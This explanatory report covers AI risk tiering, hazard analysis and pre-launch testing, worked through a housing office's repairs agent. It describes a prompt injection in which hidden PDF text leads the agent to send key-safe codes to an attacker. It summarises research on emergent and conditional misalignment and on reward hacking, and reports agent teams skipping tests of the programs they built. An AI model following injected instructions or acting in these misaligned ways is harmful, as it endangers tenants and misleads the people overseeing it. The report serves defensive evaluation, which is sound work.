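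Including misuse is important because suppliers usually leave it out when they describe a system's intended use. The programme has handled over 1,900 cases since 2019, including more than 450 from July 2025 to June 2026. Over 30% of that year's cases involved agents or other autonomous features, and nearly 30% were custom systems for particular customers. In the same period, Microsoft conducted nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features before release.

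To cope with these numbers, Microsoft has employees answer a few factual questions, and software then routes them to the relevant requirements. The company has added quality checks on the routing. A smaller organisation could copy this with a one-page form that asks factual questions such as "Can it send messages to people outside the office?", which is easier to answer honestly than "Is this high risk?"

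### Stanford's sorting of agents

Stanford University's *AI Security Framework (AISF)* sorts AI systems by risk tier, by agent category, and by whether they come from a third party whose AI tools Stanford has not approved. The risk tier (low, moderate or high) reflects how severe the consequences could be. The agent category reflects where the agent acts and who sees its output. An individual agent works for one person through that person's account, an internal workflow agent serves a department, and an external-facing agent deals with outsiders, such as applicants or patients, on Stanford's behalf.

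The person or team deploying the agent first confirms that it is in scope, which depends mainly on the data it handles. They then start a checklist and classify the system. If it is high-risk or an unapproved third-party system, the privacy and security offices must carry out a Data Risk Assessment. Otherwise, the deployer completes the checklist, certifies the answers and can launch immediately.

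Stanford describes this as a model in which scrutiny grows with both consequence and exposure, but in its table of pathways, the agent category doesn't affect which pathway a system follows. Low- and moderate-risk systems from approved sources all get self-service, whether they serve one professor or the public, and high-risk systems all get the assessment. The category affects the controls instead. For example, an external-facing agent must identify itself as AI at the start of every interaction, and Stanford recommends rolling it out in phases.

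Under one of Stanford's rules, when agents call other agents, the whole chain needs the controls for the highest category in it. A clerk's personal assistant that can instruct the repairs agent to write to tenants would count as external-facing, even though the clerk is its only user. The previous schemes address such combinations less directly.

### Which tier the repairs agent belongs in

If the housing office were a US federal agency, its repairs agent would probably be high-impact under OMB's general definition. The agent's ranking decides who waits for a plumber, which affects health and safety when a tenant reports a gas smell or water near wiring. OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes access to public housing, but that does not clearly cover repairs to a home somebody already has.

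The agent should go through all seven practices because nobody checks its bookings before it makes them. The owner might object that a clerk confirms each ranking, so the agent's output is not the principal basis for the decision. OMB does allow for AI that is used in a sensitive process without playing that role. The owner's argument would hold if the clerk read every request and often changed the order, but not if the clerk confirms rankings without reading them.

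Under Stanford's scheme the same agent is external-facing, because it writes to tenants on the office's behalf. If the supplier were not on the approved list, the agent would need a Data Risk Assessment whatever its risk tier. If the office had built the agent with approved tools, the need for an assessment would depend on the tier. An owner who rated it moderate could self-certify and launch it the same day. Stanford's stated principle is that a system needs full institutional review when it combines high-stakes decisions, in-scope data and broad external exposure, which suggests a high rating for this agent.

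The agent can qualify for the deepest review under both schemes, but the two reviews have different aims. OMB's impact assessment covers effects on the public, so reviewers should identify the tenants whose short messages move down the queue. Stanford's Data Risk Assessment is meant to protect sensitive information, so reviewers could approve the agent without noticing those tenants. An organisation that adopts another organisation's tiering scheme should check what the top-tier review examines, as well as how many systems reach it.

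### What the EU requires of deployers

As of December 2026, the EU AI Act's duties on deployers of high-risk systems do not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. This amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). One reason for the delay was a shortage of technical standards. The first harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development when European Parliament Research last updated its timeline that month (*AI Act*, 2025).

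The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the deployer's main duties. A deployer of a high-risk system must:

- use the system according to its instructions
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it
- ensure that input data under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system, and suspend it and notify the supplier and the authorities if it may present a risk
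- report serious incidents immediately
- keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise
- tell workers and their representatives before using the system in their workplace
- tell people when an Annex III system makes or assists decisions about them

A public authority must also register its use of a high-risk system, and may not use one that is missing from the EU database. Bodies governed by public law must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights, as Eduverse sets out.

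Article 26 does not require the deployer to test the system before launch. Its duties cover use and monitoring, while the provider is responsible for making the system compliant. A housing office could therefore meet every duty in the article without testing its repairs agent on its own tenants' messages. The office would also need legal advice on whether the agent falls under Annex III.

A high-risk system already in service on the relevant date is covered by these rules only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An agent launched in spring 2027 could therefore run for three years before the duties applied. They could apply sooner if the supplier redesigned the agent after December 2027, which is another reason for the office to require notice of changes.

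### How tiering goes wrong

The first weakness is that owners classify their own projects. Canadian departments answer their own questionnaires, and Stanford's deployers certify their own checklists. Under the EU Act, a provider can conclude that its Annex III system is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk, though it must document that assessment and give it to authorities on request. In each case, whoever chooses the tier may have a deadline and a budget that a full review would threaten. This concern is inferred from incentives, not from counts of misclassified projects. Honest owners can also misclassify a project because they know its plan better than its side effects.

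Opacity makes self-classification less reliable. Under the Canadian instructions, a team that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. If 8 of the housing office's 90 risk points depended on facts about the model that the supplier will not disclose, the office would record 82 points, or 49%, and drop from Level III to Level II. The team can correct this in the second assessment before production, but only if the supplier has answered by then. An organisation writing its own form should give "unknown" the highest score, so that owners have a reason to find out.

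Stanford makes inaccurate certification a disciplinary matter, which may deter lying but won't catch an honest mistake. Spot checks can catch such mistakes. Suppose the office has 40 AI uses in its low tier and four of them belong higher. If somebody outside the projects reclassifies ten chosen at random, they have a 70% chance of finding at least one of the four. If they find one, the office should check the rest.

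Another weakness is that a system's tier is based on its stated purpose, but its use can change. The repairs agent gives each request an urgency score. A year after launch, a manager notices that some tenants send many low-scoring requests and starts using the scores to decide whose complaints to ignore. The software is the same, but it now affects how tenants are treated in a way no reviewer considered. The IT department may never learn of the change, because the manager needs only a spreadsheet. Owners should ask the staff who receive the outputs what they do with them, and compare the answers with the register.

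Small changes can also go unreviewed. Canada exempts security patches, routine maintenance and retraining that does not significantly affect how a system works. This is sensible for patches, but an organisation can't tell whether retraining had a significant effect without testing the result. Even tests can miss a significant effect, as they did with Claude Code's 25-word limit.

Small losses can add up even when every update is tested. If the office accepts any update that lowers the agent's agreement with surveyors by no more than two percentage points, five updates could each lose 1.5 points and pass, taking agreement from 95% to 87.5%. Testers should compare every update with the last version that went through a full review, as well as with the version it replaces.

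Tiering can also err by placing nearly every system in the top tier. Reviewers then have less time for each one, so they review the repairs agent as hurriedly as the newsletter tool.

### What should reopen a review

Stanford University publishes the most detailed list of changes that require a live agent to be reclassified. The list includes switching to a different model, fine-tuning, and rewriting the prompt in a way that affects what the agent can do or how independently it acts. The table applies the main triggers to the repairs agent. Its last column gives the minimum work each trigger requires, after which the responsible official must sign a new decision.

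| Change | Example | Steps to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The supplier replaces the model behind the agent | Evaluation, then independent review of the results |
| New tools or permissions | The agent can now cancel bookings | Risk tier, hazard analysis and evaluation of the new action |
| New users | A second landlord's tenants start using it | Risk tier, hazard analysis and evaluation with their requests |
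| New data | The agent can now read rent records | Risk tier, privacy check, hazard analysis and evaluation |
| New purpose | Managers use urgency scores to judge complaints | All steps |
| Incident or near miss | The agent sends a gas report to the ordinary queue | Hazard analysis, a new test for the fault, evaluation |

No list covers everything, so the office also needs a general test. It can use OMB's definition of a significant modification, which is an update, or a change in the context of use, that alters the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. In practice, the owner can check whether the file behind the signed decision still describes the system in use. If it doesn't, the review should reopen, even if the change was quick and free to make.

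These triggers miss changes the owner doesn't hear about, such as unannounced supplier updates and gradual shifts in staff habits. The office should therefore run a fixed set of past requests through the agent every week and investigate any shift in the rankings. Each approval should also have an expiry date. The Government of Canada suggests more frequent reassessment for systems with high volumes, many affected clients, a fast-changing environment or a Level III or IV rating. With 10,000 requests a month, the repairs agent meets at least the first condition, so the office might let the agent's approval lapse after six months unless the head of repairs signs again.

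## How do reviewers find outcomes nobody intended?

Testers can measure how often the repairs agent ranks a gas leak too low, but only if the hazard analysis lists that failure. The main hazard analysis methods have different starting points, so reviewers tend to find different problems with each.

| Method | Where the search starts | What it finds best | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
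| Failure mode and effects analysis | Each part or step | Parts that break, stall or return wrong data | Harm that occurs while every part works |
| System-Theoretic Process Analysis | The losses the office wants to prevent | Unsafe actions, missing feedback and late hand-offs | Habits from training that no diagram shows |
| Exploration by domain experts | Difficult cases from the job | Errors that look reasonable to outsiders | Mistakes that no human colleague would make |
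| Consultation of affected people | Experience of the service | Burdens on users and obstacles to complaining | Faults that users cannot see |
| Incident records | Past failures | Known problems that could return | New failures, and old ones nobody reported |
| Red teaming | An attacker's or careless user's goal | Weak safeguards and misuse | Slow harm in ordinary use |
| Probing by AI | Large numbers of generated inputs | Rare wordings and combinations | Whatever the judging model fails to recognise |

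### Going through the parts

Engineers in aerospace and medical devices have long used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which takes a design apart and asks how each piece could fail. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, recommended it for companies' internal audits of AI. They advise teams to collect known problems first, from published research and from interviews with designers, engineers and managers. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, describe the analysis in six steps, which the housing office could follow like this:

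1. List every part or step, such as finding the tenancy record, ranking the request and booking a contractor.
2. Ask how each could fail. It might do nothing, do too little, do too much or do something else entirely.
3. Write down the effect and score its severity from 1 to 10.
4. Write down the cause and score how likely it is from 1 to 10.
5. Write down how staff would notice, and score this from 1 (very likely to notice) to 10 (very unlikely).
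6. Multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number, and deal with the highest numbers first.

Suppose the address lookup sometimes returns the flat upstairs. The office scores this failure 5 for severity, 3 for likelihood and 4 for detection, and multiplies them to get 60. A lost gas report scores 10, 2 and 3, which also gives 60, although the wrong address wastes a plumber's morning and the lost report could kill somebody. The office should therefore sort its list by severity before it looks at the multiplied scores.

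The likelihood score is also a problem. An engineer assessing a pump may have years of failure records, but nobody has such records for a new agent, so the score is a guess until testing starts. The office could leave the likelihood column blank and still get a useful list.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) extends FMEA to failures that a hardware engineer would not look for, including those in data, models, tools and organisational conditions, planning failures in agents, and communication failures in groups of agents. This version would prompt the office to ask what happens if the booking tool times out, or if its supplier changes the format of dates. These faults are common and worth finding, but an analyst who works through the parts one at a time has no obvious place to record harm that arises while every part is working correctly.

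### Working back from the harm

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts with the harm and works back to the actions and conditions that could cause it. It rests on the premise, stated in Leveson's *STPA Handbook*, that accidents can come from unsafe interactions between components even if none of them has failed. Analysts treat safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person or a program, gives commands and receives feedback, and it can give a dangerous command because its model of the situation is wrong.

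*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send email. In its example, a user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why. All three tools work correctly, and no attacker is involved. The example fits the repairs agent well, because that agent also reads private messages and writes to other people.

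The housing office would begin its analysis by listing losses. Doshi and colleagues suggest asking what each group values and then inverting it. Tenants value safety, privacy and fair treatment, so the losses include injury, disclosure of private information, and longer waits for reasons unrelated to need. The analysts then describe hazards, which are system states that could lead to a loss in bad conditions. One hazard is a dangerous defect sitting in the ordinary queue. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) notes that inverting a hazard gives a constraint, in this case that no dangerous defect may sit in that queue.

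Next, the analysts draw a diagram of who controls what. The head of repairs sets the agent's instructions and permissions. The agent ranks requests, replies to tenants and books contractors, and a clerk can change the rankings. Feedback comes through tenants' messages, contractors' job reports and complaints. The diagram already shows a gap in this feedback, because contractors report only on the jobs they receive and not on requests that the agent left at the bottom of the queue.

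The analysts then take each of the agent's actions and ask how it could be unsafe:

| Action | Missing when needed | Harmful when taken | Too early, too late or out of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank as an emergency | A dangerous defect stays in the ordinary queue | A dripping tap takes the only night plumber | The rank rises only after the tenant's third message |
| Reply or send a notice | The tenant hears nothing and assumes nobody is coming | The message reveals private information | The agent promises a visit before the contractor accepts it |
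| Book a contractor | The agent ranks the job correctly but books nobody | The contractor is not qualified to work on gas | The plasterer arrives before the plumber |

STPA also involves checking whether a continuous action, such as heating a building, stops too soon or goes on too long. This check doesn't apply here because the agent's actions are single events. The last step is to work out why each unsafe action might happen. The following three examples show what the office could learn.

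The agent might leave a request in the ordinary queue when a tenant describes a danger in a few words of poor English, such as "boiler smell, baby sick". A clerk would once have phoned to ask what kind of smell it was, but the agent has only those four words. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reports research in which models tended to invent plausible values for missing details when they should have asked. The clerk who is supposed to confirm the ranking has stopped reading the messages, and the tenant can't object because they don't know how the request was ranked. The office could add a rule, outside the model, that sends any message mentioning a smell, sparks or illness to a person.

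The agent might also send a repair notice to everyone named on a tenancy when one of them must not see it. Suppose a tenant asks for a new lock because her former partner has kicked in the door, and adds that she is staying at her sister's until the work is done. He is still a joint tenant, so the agent sends him a confirmation that repeats her message. An FMEA of the separate parts could easily miss this failure, because the tenancy record is accurate, the message tool works, and keeping all the tenants informed is normally good service.

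Doshi and colleagues would turn the office's requirement into rules that software enforces outside the agent. The rules are of four kinds: they block flows of information, require actions, allow actions without asking, or require a person's confirmation before an action. The office could block the text of a tenant's message from reaching anybody else on the tenancy, and require the clerk's approval before a second tenant gets any notice. In a formal model of the calendar agent, an automatic checker quickly found ways for private data to leak, but it found none once the researchers had added rules and confirmation steps. That result covers a simplified model with correctly labelled data, and an office that forgot to mark a message as private would lose the protection.

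The third unsafe action involves an attacker. A language model receives the office's instructions and the tenant's message as one stream of text, and it has no fully reliable way to distinguish which parts it should follow. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing instructions in text that the agent will read. A clerk would not see white letters on a white page in an attached PDF, but the agent would read them. Doshi and colleagues describe a case on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, in which injected instructions led an agent to read private files and publish them. Zhou warns that harmless messages can also resemble an attack by accident.

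Suppose the repairs agent can look up the codes for buildings' key safes, because contractors need them. An attacker reports a dripping tap in somebody else's block and attaches a PDF. In a hidden line of the PDF, the attacker writes that the contractor has changed and gives an email address for the code. The unsafe action is sending a code to an address supplied in a message. The organisation can prevent this by having a separate program release codes only to the contractor on a confirmed booking, whatever the agent writes.

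The office could instead use a second model to screen messages for hidden instructions, but Doshi and colleagues point out that a persistent attacker may need only one success. If the screen catches 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 100 has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

### How STPA compares with failure mode analysis

Rismani and colleagues applied FMEA and STPA to a text-to-image system, covering its training data, its combination with other models, and its use by artists. Each method produced 22 entries for the training data. For the combination with other models, FMEA identified 14 failures and STPA identified 16 unsafe actions. Both methods revealed that a filter meant to remove other languages might also delete new English words, many of which come from marginalised groups. Only STPA revealed problems between teams, such as the responsible-AI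 team giving its filtering requirements to the product team too late. This is useful to reviewers because such a delay can make even a working filter ineffective.

Each analysis took the lead author 10 to 12 hours, on top of workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight specialists. The same person led both methods, so ideas from one may have carried over to the other. The researchers also describe their lists as illustrative, so the similar totals are weak evidence that the methods are equally productive.

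Comparisons from other fields favour STPA. *A system safety approach* (2019) reports that STPA identified more causal scenarios than FMEA in a radiotherapy system. Teikari's review of hazard methods for nuclear control systems found that STPA had sometimes revealed faults that older methods had missed. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adds that machine-learning practitioners valued the way STPA starts with harms.

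Evidence comparing the methods is still limited. These studies count or describe the scenarios that analysts produced, and a longer list may just contain more unlikely ones. A better test would have separate teams analyse the same AI system with different methods, then check which lists included the failures that later occurred. Until researchers do this on a reasonable scale, the main reason to use STPA is that it suits systems that can cause harm even when every part works. The office could use STPA for the repairs service as a whole and FMEA for the booking tool, the address lookup and other parts with a clear function.

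### Learning from people and past failures

Both methods depend on what the analysts know. An engineer may not realise that a bulging ceiling is more urgent than a steady drip, but any experienced surveyor would. The office could give a surveyor, a clerk and a contractor 30 difficult past requests. Working alone, each would first write down the worst plausible thing the agent could do with each request. They would then compare notes and change one fact at a time, such as moving the leak closer to the fuse box or making the tenant 85 years old.

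A list of risk types helps keep such a session from covering only the risks the group already worries about. Zhou offers six: factual errors and omissions, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy and security, bias, instability after changes, and deliberate misuse. When the group reaches advice, the clerk might remember that tenants ask whether it is safe to sleep in a room with black mould, which is a medical question. Raji and colleagues recommend avoiding yes/no questions in checklists, because such questions encourage box-ticking. For example, "How would the agent find out that a tenant uses a wheelchair?" gets a more useful answer than "Have you considered disability?"

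Experts tend to imagine the mistakes that a colleague might make. A surveyor probably wouldn't think to check whether adding "thank you" to a message changes its rank, because those words would never change a surveyor's opinion.

People outside the organisation see other problems. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to a tool that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Eight people from the city, the municipal ombudsman and civil society groups took part, and six of them corrected a map of the system in workshops. The tool applies written legal rules and contains no learned model, but the analysis still identified hazards that the researchers could not have found in the city's public register of algorithms.

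An ombudsman's researcher asked what would happen if a citizen's records were out of date. A civil society adviser pointed out that the register could not show the conditions in which caseworkers made decisions. Caseworkers might be short of time, and they had to justify any departure from the tool's recommendation to quality-control staff. They formally had the final say, but agreeing with the tool was easier. The housing office should look for similar pressure on the clerk who confirms rankings, especially if a manager starts counting how often the clerk changes them.

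No benefit claimants took part in the Dutch study, and the ombudsman's staff doubted that system maps suited their work, which starts from the citizen. Intermediaries can describe patterns across many cases, but they hear mostly from people who managed to complain. The housing office should therefore also talk to tenants directly, including some with little English, and ask them to describe the last repair that went wrong. Even then, tenants couldn't tell that the agent had ranked their request too low, because they would know only that the plumber took a week.

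Complaints and incident records can fill part of that gap if somebody reads them together. According to the Dutch city's impact assessment, staff did not track error measures, and errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". De Troya and colleagues warn that if staff also handle complaints one at a time, nobody may notice a systematic fault, and the developer may never get a request to fix it.

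The housing office has years of complaints about repairs. Before launch, staff could group them by cause and ask whether the agent could make the same mistakes, and how often. If one message in 500 describes a fault in wording that clerks used to misread, an agent that misreads it every time would make 20 such mistakes a month. The supplier's incident reports and other landlords' experiences would add cases the office has not met. But old records do not cover failures that only an AI system would produce, which is one reason to attack the agent before launch.

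### Attacking the system before others do

In red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The housing office would give its testers a copy of the agent, connected to invented tenants and a booking tool that doesn't send anyone out. Each tester would get a goal from the hazard list, such as obtaining a key-safe code or a same-day visit for a dripping tap. They would record every attempt, including failures. Afterwards, staff would try to reproduce each success and turn it into a repeatable test. Some testers should also play confused or angry tenants, because a system can misbehave in response to ordinary frustration as well as deliberate attacks.

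*Organization Matters* (2025), based on interviews with 15 red teamers, reports that red teaming often takes place after development and just before release, with limited involvement of users. By then the team can adjust a prompt, but it has little time to remove a tool or redesign a form. The office would do better to attack an early prototype first, while it can still decide that the agent does not need access to key-safe codes, and then attack the version due to launch.

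*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) notes that red teaming by hand needs skilled people and a lot of time, and may still miss some kinds of attack. Programs can do part of the work. In a common arrangement, one model writes an attack, the target system responds, a third model judges the response, and the first model revises its attack.

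*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compared automated and manual attempts on the same challenges. Automated attempts succeeded more often on most of them, and did best on those that needed systematic exploration or pattern matching. People sometimes did better on challenges that needed creative reasoning. Practitioners seem less convinced, since 11 of the 15 red teamers interviewed for *Organization Matters* had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available. Those interviews date from 2025 or earlier, and models and tools have improved since.

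The success rates of people and programs are also hard to compare. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) explains that open competitions attract beginners as well as experts, so the average human attempt is a poor guide to what a skilled attacker could do. A program may make orders of magnitude more attempts, so even a low success rate can mean many break-ins. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) adds that the field has no standard definition of success. It would be reasonable to use programs for breadth and people for new ideas, but there is too little evidence to determine how an office should divide its budget between them.

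AI systems can also look for harm that involves no attack. A model could rewrite 500 past requests in 20 ways each, varying the spelling, length, tone and language, to produce 10,000 messages for the agent to rank. If a second model judged the results and wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless ones, staff would read about 200 false alarms to find perhaps ten real faults. Metamorphic testing would be simpler, since ordinary code could list the requests whose rank changed when they were rewritten.

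A model can also help write the hazard analysis, which is attractive because STPA takes so much labour. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes such a tool and then applies STPA to the tool itself. The hazards include an unlogged model call and a doctored system description that steers the analysis. An office that pasted a supplier's brochure into such a tool could get a hazard list shaped by what the supplier chose to mention. Staff should write their own list before using the model to look for gaps, so that its suggestions don't limit their search.

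### Why testing the parts separately misleads

Many of these methods encourage reviewers to focus on the system's intended task. Research on fine-tuning shows why they should also test the system outside that task. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, usually to suit it to a particular job. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users in these examples had not asked for flawed code, and the answers did not mention the flaws. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming.

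Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on insecure code sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice, while a model fine-tuned on secure code did not. They called this effect emergent misalignment: training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly in unrelated ones. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the rate was 20% on eight questions the original researchers had picked out as interesting, and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better guide to how common the behaviour was. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a rate of about 50% for GPT-4.1, a later model.

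Other researchers have produced the effect with different training data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used wrong advice on subjects including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, and subtle errors are harder for reviewers to spot in a training set. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers to 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of unrelated prompts. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites research in which reward hacking during a developer's real training also produced the effect. Reward hacking is when a model learns to score well without doing the task properly.

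The effect does not appear in every model. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on flawed code, twice each. Only two of the 12, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed the effect both times. It usually appeared late in training, after the model had largely learned the task. In five of the seven training runs that produced it, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned. Developers can use this remedy only if they test during training for behaviour unrelated to the task.

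Such tests can also miss misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of flawed code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was flawed code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. But when the researchers asked for the answers in the form of code, the rate rose to 25%. It was still 22.3% when only 20% of the mixture was flawed code. Further training on 10,000 helpful examples did not remove the problem. In another experiment, they trained a model on recipes, one in five of which was a fish dish with a poisonous ingredient. The model answered normally when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip.

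Suppose the supplier fine-tunes the repairs agent on the office's old replies, some of which wrongly told tenants to pay for repairs themselves. The reviewers should test whether the agent now gives bad advice about other things, such as safety or legal rights. They should write some of those questions in the style of the old replies, because a general safety test might not trigger the behaviour. The office will need to ask the supplier what data it used for the training.

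Components that pass tests separately can also cause trouble when combined. OpenAI found this in 2025 with a GPT-4o update whose changes had been tested separately. The same is true of teams of agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave programming tasks either to one agent or to a team of nine running on the same model, one managing eight programmers. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but the researchers had chosen the data so that no program could do both.

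When teams of agents running Anthropic's Mythos Preview built programs to detect sepsis, the programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than programs built by a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about one point for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A buyer therefore could not have predicted how safely a team would behave from the record of a single agent running the same model, or even from the same team's record on another task.

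Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the psychologists' term for each person in a group leaving a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it missed sick patients, or to try to fix it. Statistically controlling for these three behaviours reduced the average gap across models from 24 points to four. The explanation fitted the news task less well. All five models came from Anthropic. Because the goals conflicted, the researchers had to treat the single agent's compromise as the standard, though a hospital administrator might have chosen a different one.

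Asking the agents to review one another's work, or giving them a group chat, did not reliably close the gap. The most reliable remedy combined a written statement of the safety goals with one agent responsible for the whole program's safety and able to change any part of it. So if the supplier splits the repairs agent into separate agents for ranking, replying and booking, the hazard analysis should name the one that checks the final result, and testers should run all three together.

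The office may not control every agent involved, because contractors could use their own to accept bookings. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, warn that failures can arise between organisations' agents where no single organisation's controls reach. The drawing of who controls what should show whether a person or a program receives each booking, and whom the office would phone if its agent and a contractor's kept rescheduling the same visit.

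### Deciding when to stop searching

Two groups working separately can estimate how many hazards they have missed, though no method can show that a hazard list is complete. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake similarly, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. If one group finds n₁ hazards, the other finds n₂, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ ÷ m.

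Suppose the surveyors and clerks find 24 hazards, a group of tenants and engineers finds 20, and 12 are the same. The estimated total is 40. The groups have found 32 different hazards between them, so about eight remain. The formula assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find. In practice both groups will notice the obvious ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The office should expect to have missed more than eight hazards, and these are likely to be the hardest to imagine.

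## How much can testing show before launch?

Testing can put a likely upper limit on how often a known fault occurs in cases like those tested, but it cannot show that the fault never occurs. If the housing office runs 300 past requests through its repairs agent and finds nothing wrong, the agent could still fail on about 100 requests a month.

### From a feared behaviour to a measured rate

The hazard analysis gives testers a list of behaviours to look for. Suppose one of them is that the agent promises a tenant a visit it has not booked. The test lead could measure this in five steps:

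1. Define the failure so that two people would count it in the same way. For example, the reply gives a day or time for a visit, and ten minutes later the booking system holds no matching booking.
2. Draw past messages at random from a whole year, so that broken boilers appear as often as they do in real life.
3. Run the exact version due to launch on a copy of the office's systems, several times for each message.
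4. Grade every run. Ordinary code can look for the booking, but a person or a second model has to judge whether the reply promised a visit.
5. Check the grader by having people mark a sample again, including runs that it passed.

The failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of runs, and a rate calculated across all messages can hide a serious fault in handling a rare kind. Suppose 100 of the office's 10,000 monthly messages describe emergencies. A random sample of 300 messages would contain about three emergencies, and an agent that missed one emergency in three would still have a 30% chance of getting all three right. To measure how often the agent misses emergencies, the office needs a separate sample of only past emergencies.

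Microsoft's open-source framework ASSERT turns an organisation's written policies for an agent into repeatable tests. Staff would still have to check that each test matches the policy's intent.

These five steps measure propensity, which is what a system tends to do in ordinary use. A capability test measures what a system can do at its best. One correct booking proves that the agent can book a plumber, but it is little evidence of how often it will. The office mostly needs to know propensity, except when testing deliberate attacks. If a tester can talk the agent into releasing a key-safe code even once, the office should treat that as a finding, whatever the average rate.

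### The arithmetic of clean tests

If the agent fails on a share p of requests, the chance that it passes all n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. If all n tests pass, 3/n is the approximate upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence.

| Tests, all passed | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a month in 10,000 requests | Chance that the tests would reveal a 1-in-1,000 fault |
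|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 1,000 | 3% |
| 300 | about 1% | 100 | 26% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 10 | 95% |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | 1 | almost 100% |

The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above 1%, fewer than one in 20 sets of 300 tests would find no failures. It does not mean that this agent has a 95% chance of failing less than 1% of the time, because that chance would also depend on what the office knew about the agent before testing. If the tests find failures, the limit rises to about 1.6% for one failure in 300 and about 2.6% for three.

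The rule of three also assumes that the tests are independent, which is often untrue. Writing 300 different test messages is slow, so a tester might write 30 and produce ten variants of each by changing the address or the wording. If the agent handles one message about a dripping tap correctly, it will probably handle the other nine too, so they add little information. Statisticians allow for this with the formula

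effective sample = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of variants of each message and ρ is the correlation between their results. With n = 300, m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the effective sample is 300 ÷ 5.5, or about 55. The highest plausible failure rate is then 5.5%, or 550 requests a month, although the test report would still list 300 passes.

When every test passes, the office cannot estimate ρ from the results, so it has to assume a value or take one from earlier versions that failed some tests. Collecting more messages from different tenants is safer. Variants help show whether wording changes the result, but they are a poor substitute for new cases.

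### Repeated runs and reliability

An agent that succeeds on 95% of independent runs will succeed eight times in a row only about 66% of the time (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). If a tenant's repair takes eight exchanges, from the first report to the follow-up visit, one error may send the plumber on the wrong day.

Two very different agents can also both average 95%. One fails on a random 5% of runs, whatever the message. The other always fails on the same 5% of messages, perhaps those about shared boilers, and always succeeds on the rest. The office can avoid the second agent's failures by sending messages about shared boilers to a clerk. Running every message five times would probably show which agent the office has, but running each message once would not.

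Rabanser and colleagues, whose measure of consistency came up earlier, divide an agent's reliability into four properties, borrowing from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures kill people. The office could test them like this:

| Property | What the office wants to know | How it could test this |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent treat the same message in the same way each time? | Run each message five times and compare the results, the actions and the cost |
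| Robustness | Does it still work when wording, tools or data formats change? | Rephrase messages, make one tool call in five fail, and rename fields in the records |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence show when it is likely to be wrong? | Ask for a confidence score after each task and compare it with the result |
| Safety | How often does it break a rule, and how badly? | Mark every run for violations and grade their severity |

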